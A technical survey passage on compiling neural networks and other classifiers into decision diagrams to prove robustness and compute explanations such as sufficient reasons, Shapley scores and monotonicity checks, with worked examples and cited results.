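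Boosting is a machine-learning technique that combines weak predictors into a strong one. Tang and colleagues' version starts from a list of all 2ⁿ inputs to a neuron with their correct outputs and builds the diagram from the top down. At each depth, it chooses the feature that best predicts the output and splits every node on that feature. It then merges nodes where a similar share of inputs have the output yes. Merging can combine partial inputs that still need different treatment, so the diagram may test a feature again further down, which an OBDD would not allow. The algorithm stops when the error is below 1/2ⁿ, which means the diagram gives the correct output for all 2ⁿ inputs.

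The diagram's guaranteed size depends on the neuron's margin ρ, which is the distance between the threshold and the closest sum, divided by the total of the absolute weights, for whichever equivalent weights make it largest. For a neuron with n inputs, the bound is of order (n²/ρ⁴) ln(1/ρ). If the neuron takes a majority vote of nine inputs, ρ is 1/9 and the expression is over a million, while a complete decision tree needs only 511 tests. At these sizes, the evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiment, not the theorem. Listing every combination of input values is infeasible for a neuron with 100 inputs, but the whole-number method can handle such a neuron if the weights are small.

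The ten networks differed greatly in robustness, although they shared a design and a training set. The average number of pixels one had to flip ranged from 1.83 to 7.87 across the networks. Shi and colleagues had made the same point in their 2020 paper with two digit networks that were both highly accurate but very different in robustness, so an analyst could not have chosen between them by test accuracy.

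### Learning the diagram by queries

A variant of L* can also learn the OBDD from the network's outputs. L* needs equivalence queries, which no method can answer exactly for recurrent networks in general, but a SAT solver can answer them for a network with a fixed list of yes-no inputs.

Shih uses this method on binarized neural networks, in which every weight and every neuron's output is +1 or −1. A neuron's output therefore depends only on how many of its inputs agree in sign with their weights. If m of n inputs agree, the sum is m − (n − m) = 2m − n, so it reaches the neuron's threshold when m is at least some whole number. The usual normalization step, which rescales the sum with real-valued parameters, only changes that minimum. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) turned such counting conditions into the first exact Boolean formula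 for a deep neural network.

The learning algorithm builds a candidate OBDD, translates it into a formula with five clauses per node, and joins this to the network's formula and the condition that the two outputs differ. If the solver finds an input that satisfies the combined formula, the learner uses this counterexample to correct the diagram. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the diagram and the network agree on all inputs, a result that requires neither sampling nor an error tolerance ε.

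The solver can also restrict its search to a region, such as all images that differ from a given one in at most r pixels. The learned diagram is then exact inside the region but may be wrong outside it. For example, a neuron that computes "feature 1, or both 2 and 3" outputs yes on the input with all three features and on the three inputs that differ from it in one feature. If the region consists of these four inputs, the learned diagram can be the constant "yes", which has perfect fidelity inside the region but is wrong on three of the four inputs outside it.

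Shih compiled the 256-pixel network around a 0, an 8 and a drawing of a smile, with a limit of one hour:

| Centre of the region | Pixels changed, at most | Images in the region | OBDD nodes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 3 | 2,796,417 | none (constant) | under 1 |
| Digit 0 | 6 | 377,519,940,289 | 1,469 | 450 |
| Digit 8 | 6 | 377,519,940,289 | 3,345 | 3,486 |
| Smile | 5 | 8,987,138,113 | 3,269 | 1,661 |

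A constant diagram proves that the network gives the same answer throughout the region. With six changes allowed around the 0, the network classifies exactly 20,413,779 images, or 0.005%, as an 8. Around the 8, it mistakes 181,664,350 images, or 0.05%, for a 0. The smile needed a larger diagram than either digit at the same radius, perhaps because training did nothing to make the network behave regularly near such an image.

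The region's 377 billion images are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^77 that 256 pixels allow. After reducing the images to 8 × 8 pixels, Shih compiled a network of the filter type over all possible images. A fully connected binarized network with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and an accuracy of 94% was harder to compile. In the hour allowed, Shih could compile it for up to seven changed pixels around a digit but only up to four around the smile.

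Most of the running time goes to the solver, which is called once for each node of the final diagram. The learner's own queries to the network also add to the running time. There can be about six times as many queries as the square of the number of nodes, or 67 million for a diagram with 3,345 nodes.

### Building the diagram layer by layer

The learner uses the network's formula only to check its guesses. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) instead builds the diagrams directly from the network's layers. The diagram for the condition "at least k of n inputs agree" is a grid in which each agreement moves one row down and each disagreement moves one column across. The grid needs k(n − k + 1) nodes, or 2,550 for 50 out of 100, so compiling a single binarized neuron always takes little computation.

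The tool combines the diagrams of all neurons in a layer into one that relates the layer's inputs to its outputs. It then joins this diagram to that of the next layer and removes the variables in between. It compiles each layer only for the patterns that the previous layer can produce from the chosen region, which saves much of the work. The result is one diagram for each class, containing exactly the inputs that the network assigns to that class.

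Zhang and colleagues trained twelve networks on the ten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after shrinking most of the images. On the five smallest networks, they tried to compile the decisions for every possible input:

| Pixels | Neurons in the hidden layers | Accuracy | Time for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12% | almost none |
| 16 | 32 | 29% | 0.8 s |
| 16 | 64 and 32 | 25% | 28 s |
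| 36 | 15 and 10 | 27% | 10,925 s |
| 64 | 10 | 49% | none within 8 hours |

The largest fully compiled network classifies 6 × 6 pixel images with 27% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. Compiling it took three hours and 153 million nodes of working memory. Exact compilation over all inputs was infeasible for fully connected networks of any practical use.

The tool can compile much larger networks when it covers only a small region around an input. With up to four changed pixels, it compiled all eight of the larger networks around all ten test images. It succeeded in 75 of 80 cases with five changes and 48 of 80 with six. The number of neurons in a layer mattered more than the number of pixels. At four changes, one network with 784 pixels and 30 first-layer neurons took 6.6 seconds, while a network with 100 pixels and 100 first-layer neurons took 1,429 seconds. A layer of 100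 neurons can produce far more output patterns than a layer of 30, and the diagram has to represent those that occur.

This approach is also much faster than learning by queries. The learner took 403 seconds for a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons at six changes. Zhang and colleagues' method took about 3 seconds for a network with 64 inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten classes. Different hardware is unlikely to explain a more than 100-fold difference.

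Once the diagrams are built, counting the misclassified images in a region is fast. An earlier tool, NPAQ, uses a SAT-based method to estimate the count, with a guarantee that the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% probability. Zhang and colleagues' method was 5 to 1,340 times faster and gives exact counts, which they used to check NPAQ's guarantee. Of NPAQ's 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within the factor of 1.8, though a shortfall that small could be due to chance.

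In one network with 71% accuracy, an average of 39% of the images within three pixel changes of the original were "adversarial". This term covers every image that the network does not assign to the true digit, and the network misclassified six of the ten unaltered images, so the average reflects poor accuracy at least as much as sensitivity to small changes. The 784-pixel network with 30 neurons in its first layer misclassified only one of the ten. For eight of the ten, the tool proved that changing up to six pixels never alters the decision. Each proof covers about 320 trillion images.

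### When the original network is not binary

These guarantees concern a network with yes-no inputs and step activations, so they apply in full if the network in use has that form. Engineers use binarized networks on small devices because they save memory and energy. A binarized neuron only counts agreements between its inputs and weights, so its answer does not depend on how a processor rounds.

But the step network is often itself a surrogate for another network. Shih and Tang and colleagues both trained their filter networks with sigmoid activations, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1, and then replaced these with steps. In Tang and colleagues' example, accuracy fell from 99.73% to 99.22%. With two classes, this means the networks disagree on between 0.51% and 1.05% of the test images. That is high fidelity, but it applies only to ordinary digits. Nobody measured the agreement on altered images,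 which are the subject of a robustness proof.

The two kinds of network can give different answers when a neuron's sum is close to its threshold. Suppose three hidden neurons have sums of 0.1, 0.1 and −5, and the network answers yes if their outputs add up to at least 1.5. Step functions turn these sums into 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is yes, but sigmoids turn them into about 0.52, 0.52 and 0.01, so the answer is no. One such image inside a region is enough to make the proof fail for the original network. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that reducing a network's precision can destroy properties that held before. Reducing precision could also create properties that the original network lacked.

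To extend a proof about the step network to the original network, an analyst would have to show that the two agree throughout the region. That requires verifying a real-valued network, which binarizing was meant to avoid. The simplest solution is to deploy the step network and accept the loss of accuracy.

Converting greyscale images to black and white is less of a limitation if the deployed system does the same. A proof for up to three flipped pixels then covers every change to the greyscale image that moves at most three pixels across the cut-off, however many others change without crossing it. It doesn't cover a slight brightening of the whole image that moves more than three pixels across the cut-off.

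### Models that are closer to logic from the start

Some recent work uses models that need less translation. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn which Boolean gates to use in place of multiplications. Such a network is already a sparse circuit, so it has no neurons to compile. The researchers use a SAT solver to check robustness and fairness over all inputs, and they report good predictive performance on five benchmark datasets. They do not build a decision diagram, so each new question requires another search.

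More recent compilation work targets random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) converts the trees and the vote into a circuit, then converts the circuit into a decision graph that supports fast explanations. For binarized networks, researchers are trying other formalisms. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) uses integer programming, and *From Constraints to Causality* (2026) uses Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent processes.

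## Explanations and robustness computed from a decision graph

Compiling a classifier can take hours, which is worthwhile only if the graph makes other questions quick to answer. A small example is the function "feature 1, or both 2 and 3", whose OBDD has one node for each feature and tests them in numerical order.

### Reasons for a single decision

Suppose an input has all three features, so the answer is yes. A *sufficient reason* is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. This decision has two sufficient reasons: feature 1 alone, and features 2 and 3 together. Features 1 and 2 together also guarantee a yes, but that set is not minimal because feature 1 is enough by itself.

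A *necessary reason* is a minimal set of feature values such that the decision stays guaranteed only if the input keeps at least one of them. Here the necessary reasons are "1 or 2" and "1 or 3". Removing both features in either pair changes the answer to no, but removing only one does not.

The *complete reason* contains both the sufficient and the necessary reasons. It is the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and is built only from the input's own feature values, using AND and OR. Here it is "1, or both 2 and 3", and each alternative is a sufficient reason. The same condition can be written as "(1 or 2) and (1 or 3)", where each requirement is a necessary reason. The complete reason matches the decision function here only because the input has every feature and no feature counts against a yes. For an input with feature 1 but not 2 or 3, the complete reason is just "feature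 1".

An operator that Darwiche describes yields the complete reason in one pass over an OBDD. At each node, the reason is

(reason on the branch taken) and (the feature keeps its value, or reason on the other branch).

A "yes" leaf counts as true and a "no" leaf as false. For the input with all three features, the node for feature 3 gives "3", the node for feature 2 gives "2 and 3", and the root gives "1, or both 2 and 3". Each node takes one step, so the running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

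*On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020) describes how to find a single sufficient reason by starting with the whole input and trying to drop each feature in turn. A feature can be dropped if the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. To test this for a "yes" decision on an OBDD, one follows both branches at every dropped feature and checks that no path reaches a "no" leaf. The reason found can depend on the order in which features are tried. For example, trying feature 1 first might leave features 2 and 3, while trying feature 2 first might leave only feature 1.

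### The distance to a different decision

The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of features one must change to flip it. With yes-no features, this is the size of the smallest necessary reason, which is two for the input with all three features. An OBDD gives the number directly, without a list of reasons. For a yes decision, the distance r is 0 at a "no" leaf and infinite at a "yes" leaf, and at every other node

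r = min(r on the branch taken, 1 + r on the other branch).

The node for feature 3 gets min(∞, 1 + 0) = 1, the node for feature 2 gets min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, and the root gets min(∞, 1 + 1) = 2. For a no decision, the two leaf values swap. This linear-time method comes from *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). Shi, Shih and colleagues prove in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) that the problem is coNP-complete without a compiled form.

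Shi and colleagues also compute the average robustness over all possible inputs. Their algorithm starts with the set of yes inputs. In each round, it keeps only the inputs that stay in the set after any single change, and counts how many remain. In the example, there are five yes inputs, and one remains after the first round and none after the second, so four have robustness 1 and one has robustness 2. The no inputs need a separate run. Each round combines many diagrams, so the intermediate results can grow exponentially even if the first diagram is small.

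### Exact feature scores

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, rank features by importance, whereas sufficient reasons do not. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in the set S keep the input's values and the others are random. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v(S) when that feature is added to S, taken over all orders of adding the features.

Suppose each random feature is present half the time. For the input with all three features, v is 5/8 with nothing fixed, 3/4 with only feature 2 or only feature 3 fixed, and 1 for every other set. Feature 1 then scores 5/24, and features 2 and 3 score 2/24 each. The scores add up to 3/8, the difference between the output of 1 for this input and the average output of 5/8.

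Applied directly, the definition requires 2ⁿ sets for n features. An OBDD avoids this by storing a polynomial A(t) at each node, in which the coefficient of tᵏ is the sum of v over all sets of k fixed features. The rule at a node is

A = t × A(branch taken) + ½ (A(branch taken) + A(other branch)).

The first term covers the sets that fix the node's feature, and the second covers those that leave it random. Each feature that a path skips multiplies the polynomial by 1 + t. At the root of the example this gives 5/8 + (5/2)t + 3t² + t³, whose coefficients are the sums of v over the sets of each size. To score one feature, the analyst runs the calculation with that feature always fixed and again with it always random, then takes a weighted sum of the differences. The running time is polynomial in the size of the graph. The method assumes the features are independent, which is rarely true of real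 data.

A feature value can have a nonzero score even if it appears in no sufficient reason. For the input where only feature 1 is present, neither the absence of feature 2 nor the absence of feature 3 appears in any sufficient reason, yet each scores −1/24 because it lowers the average output while feature 1 is still random. A nonzero score therefore does not show that the decision on this input depends on the feature.

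### Cheap and costly questions

*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares compiled forms by their size and by which questions can be answered from them in polynomial time. The forms are circuits of ANDs and ORs, with negation applied only to single features. In a *decomposable* circuit (DNNF), the parts joined by an AND share no features. In a *deterministic* decomposable circuit (d-DNNF), the parts joined by an OR are also never true together. An OBDD is a special case with a fixed feature order. Each added restriction allows more questions to be answered in polynomial time, but makes the circuit much larger for some functions.

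Audemard and colleagues translate questions about classifiers into this map's basic operations. In the table, "cheap" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "costly" means that none exists unless P = NP. The reasons and distances are for yes decisions.

| Question | Any circuit | DNNF | d-DNNF | OBDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does any input get a yes? | costly | cheap | cheap | cheap |
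| Does every yes require feature x? | costly | cheap | cheap | cheap |
| How many inputs get a yes? | costly | costly | cheap | cheap |
| What is one sufficient reason? | costly | costly | cheap | cheap |
| How many changes flip the decision? | costly | costly | cheap | cheap |
| What are the Shapley scores, with independent features? | costly | costly | cheap | cheap |
| Does the decision ever depend on feature x? | costly | costly | unknown | cheap |
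| Do two classifiers always agree? | costly | costly | unknown | cheap |
| Can adding feature x ever turn a yes into a no? | costly | costly | costly | cheap |

Counting the yes inputs of a d-DNNF takes polynomial time because one can multiply the counts at each AND and add them at each OR, after adjusting for missing features. A polynomial-time method for Shapley scores would also give one for counting, since the number of yes inputs can be worked out from the average output, and the average output from the sum of the scores. For the two unknown entries, a randomized polynomial-time test exists, but nobody has found a polynomial-time test that is always right.

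The last question in the table is about monotonicity. To answer it, one checks that every input with a yes when x is set to absent also has a yes when x is set to present. Checking all the features on an OBDD takes time quadratic in the size of the OBDD, according to *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*.

Dependence on a protected feature, such as sex, is even easier to check, because a fully reduced OBDD tests a feature only if that feature affects some decision. One can also count how often a feature matters. In the example, flipping feature 1 changes the answer for three of the four combinations of the other features, while flipping feature 2 changes it for one. But a graph that never tests ethnicity may still test postcode, so passing this check does not rule out indirect discrimination.

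The same checks can reveal unexpected behavior in a neural network. Shi and colleagues compiled a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s and found that most pixels could push the decision in only one direction. Some pixels had no effect, including a block near the middle of the image. These pixels fed a single filter output that had effectively no influence on the final neuron.

### Features with more than two values

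When features can take more than two values, a complete reason can be needlessly narrow because it can mention only the exact values in the input. A *general reason* can use any condition that the input's values satisfy, such as "normal or high" for a normal heart rate.

Zhang and Darwiche illustrate the difference with a classifier that diagnoses three types of a disease, numbered 0 to 2. Its features are blood pressure and heart rate, each low, normal or high, and a CT scan, which is positive or negative. A patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan gets a diagnosis of type 2. The complete reason is that blood pressure is high and either the heart rate is normal or the scan is positive. The general reason yields two sufficient reasons:

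- blood pressure is low or high, and heart rate is normal or high
- blood pressure is high, and the scan is positive

The first shows that low blood pressure would have led to the same diagnosis, which the complete reason conceals.

General reasons are also better for identifying what would change a decision, because every violation of a general necessary reason is certain to change it. One necessary reason from the complete reason is "blood pressure is high". Changing blood pressure to normal changes the diagnosis, but changing it to low does not. The general version is "blood pressure is low or high", which is violated only if blood pressure is normal. The other general necessary reason is "the scan is positive, or heart rate is normal or high", which is violated only if the scan is negative and heart rate is low.

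A doctor may instead want to know why the patient does not have type 0. To answer this, Zhang and Darwiche merge types 1 and 2 into a single class, "not type 0", and compute the general necessary reasons for that class. There are three, and violating any of them leads to type 0:

| Change to the patient's results | Unchanged |
|---|---|
| negative scan and low heart rate | high blood pressure |
| low heart rate, with low or normal blood pressure | positive scan |
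| normal blood pressure and negative scan | normal heart rate |

Changing only blood pressure to normal moves the diagnosis from type 2 to type 1, but reaching type 0 takes at least two changes.

General reasons matter even more when a variable's values are numeric ranges. Darwiche gives a decision tree that returns yes for a person aged 42 with a body mass index of 28. The complete reason only restates the person's ranges, age 40 or over and an index from 27 up to 30. The general reason is much closer to what people expect from an explanation. It is that the person is at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25.

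### Checking rules with a SAT solver

Stepka and colleagues derive Boolean formulas for a SAT solver from multi-valued decision diagrams, which are like OBDDs but can have more than two branches at a node. To check a property, they add a condition describing a violation of it. If no input satisfies the combined formula, the property holds for every input. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample and can then list others.

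Two kinds of property can be checked. An *if-then rule* requires a given class whenever certain features are within stated ranges. *Feature monotonicity* requires that, with some features fixed, the decision flips at most once as another feature increases. To find a violation, one joins three copies of the classifier's formula, with increasing values of that feature, and searches for inputs that give the outputs yes, no, yes or no, yes, no.

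They checked the monotonicity of their ten credit classifiers for a wealthy, debt-free applicant with steady employment in a mid-paying profession and a top payment record. A classifier passed if its rating never went from positive to negative and back to positive as the applicant's assets increased. Seven passed, including all five that had broken every if-then rule. One of the three that failed had obeyed seven of the eleven rules, more than any other classifier. Passing is a weak result because the check allows one flip in either direction. A classifier that approves poor applicants and rejects rich ones passes, and so does one that ignores assets.

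Once the diagram exists, an analyst can check an if-then rule without a SAT solver by deleting the branches that the rule excludes and seeing whether any remaining path leads to the wrong answer. This takes a single pass through the diagram. The largest diagram tested had only 260 nodes, so the check should take far less than the 3.4 seconds that the solver needed on average. The SAT formula is more useful for combining the classifier with other logical constraints or with a model of a larger system.

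### Compile or solve directly

João Marques-Silva and colleagues prefer to compute each explanation directly from the classifier, usually with a solver. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) argues against compilation because the compiled forms are exponentially large in the worst case, which is common in practice. It adds that the gap in performance between the two approaches is often significant, and that past compilation work covered only two classes and yes-no features. Zhang and Darwiche's algorithm has since removed the restriction to yes-no features, but the objection about size remains. Darwiche and Marquis themselves cite a theorem that, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, no form that allows fast checks of logical consequences can represent every formula in polynomial size.

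The criticism is especially clear for naive Bayes classifiers, because compiling them is NP-hard but explaining their decisions is easy. In the example, feature 1 adds 2 to the base-2 log-odds if present and subtracts 2 if absent, and features 2 and 3 each add or subtract 1. An input with all three has a total of 4, and the answer is yes if the total is at least 0. Leaving feature 1 open could lower the total by 4, and leaving either of the others open could lower it by 2. Any set of features can stay open as long as their possible drops add up to at most 4. Leaving 2 and 3 open gives the sufficient reason "feature 1", and leaving 1 open gives "2 and 3". To find a shortest reason, one leaves features open in order of possible drop, smallest first. This takes a fraction of a second even for thousands of features, far more than an exact compiler is guaranteed to handle.

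Compilation is usually defended on the grounds that one compiled graph can answer many questions. Darwiche and Marquis describe the aim as moving most of the work into a first phase and spreading it over all later queries. Stepka and colleagues' largest network took 280 seconds to compile and 3.4 seconds per check. If checking the network directly took 10 seconds each time, compiling it first would take less total time from the 43rd check onward. That would save time for a bank that has to explain thousands of decisions by the same model, but not for an auditor with three questions.

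Whether to compile depends on the kind of question as well as the number of questions. Shi and colleagues concede that SAT-based methods scale better for questions that ask whether an input with some property exists, such as the robustness of one decision. Questions that require counting, such as average robustness, are harder, and compilation is one of the few exact ways to answer them. Even for naive Bayes classifiers, the quick method for finding the reasons behind a decision does not help with counting the inputs classified as yes, which is still hard. It therefore makes sense to use a direct method for a few explanations and to compile when the questions involve counts, equivalence or a long series of checks.

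The two camps also overlap. *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers*, which Marques-Silva co-wrote with Huang, Izza and colleagues, studies explanations for classifiers that are already compiled.

### Too many reasons, and reasons that are too long

Exact reasons can be too long or too numerous for a person to use. In *A Symbolic Approach*, a classifier identified one member of Congress as a Republican from his 16 votes. That decision had 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest listed nine votes each. Across all possible voting records, there were 506 sufficient reasons, none with fewer than nine votes.

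Even a very simple classifier can have hundreds of thousands of sufficient reasons for a single decision. A majority vote of 21 yes-no features has an OBDD with only 121 test nodes. If all 21 features are present, any 11 of them form a sufficient reason, so there are 352,716 such reasons for the decision. The complete reason can represent them all compactly, but Darwiche acknowledges that complete reasons can be too complex for people to interpret.

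*A Symbolic Approach* also offers a shorter kind of explanation, which keeps as few of the input's yes values as possible and changes the rest to no without changing the decision. Computing these explanations from an OBDD takes linear time. The Republican had voted yes seven times, but the yes votes on freezing physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime were enough for the same decision. This explanation holds only if the other 13 votes are all no, and it is easier to read than a list of nine votes because it leaves most of its conditions unstated.

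### Inputs that never occur

Sufficient reasons must hold for every combination of the remaining features, including combinations that no real case has, so they can be longer than necessary. Suppose feature 3 is always present when feature 2 is. Then feature 2 alone guarantees a yes on every input that can occur, but the standard definition still requires both features. If analysts know such constraints, they can compile them too and ignore the inputs that violate them. But often nobody can write down what makes an image or a medical record realistic.

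A reason can also seem too short. In Shi and colleagues' network for 0s and 1s, which was 98.7% accurate, three white pixels guaranteed that the network would classify an image as a 0. The researchers filled in the other 253 pixels so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. This is a weakness if someone can choose the input, but it tells us much less about how the network recognizes ordinary handwriting, where those three pixels may reliably indicate a 0.

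Averages over all inputs have the same problem. In another of their networks, which distinguishes 1s from 2s, flipping a decision took an average of 11.77 pixel changes over all possible images but only 4.47 over the test images. Nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images look like noise, so the first average reflects how the network treats noise and makes the network seem more than twice as robust as it is on digits.

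### Reasons that allow exceptions

Probabilistic reasons can be shorter than sufficient reasons and depend less on unrealistic inputs, because they only require the decision to hold with high probability. *A Symbolic Approach* discusses two related ideas. An *anchor* is a set of the input's feature values that makes the same decision highly likely under some distribution of the other features. The *same-decision probability* is the chance that the decision will stay the same once the remaining features are known, and it is 1 for a sufficient reason.

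In the three-feature example, feature 2 alone leads to a yes with probability 3/4 if the other features are independent and equally likely to be present or absent. Under the naive Bayes classifier's own probabilities, the figure is 7/9. If the features are independent, weighted counting on a d-DNNF or an OBDD computes such probabilities exactly, without sampling.

Reasons can be much shorter if they are allowed exceptions. In a majority vote of 21 features, guaranteeing a yes takes 11 present features, but seven give a yes with probability 97% if the others are random. There are still 116,280 such sets of seven.

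Probabilistic reasons are also harder to search for, because fixing another feature at its true value can lower the probability of the decision, whereas a sufficient reason stays sufficient. For the input with only feature 1, the probability of a yes is 5/8 before any feature is fixed and falls to 1/2 once feature 2 is fixed as absent. Dropping features one at a time can therefore miss a smaller set that also meets the target.

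The explanation also depends on the assumed distribution of features. Feature 2 alone would meet a 76% target under the classifier's own probabilities but miss it if every feature were equally likely to be present or absent. A bank could therefore give an applicant different reasons for the same decision by the same model, depending on which population it assumed.
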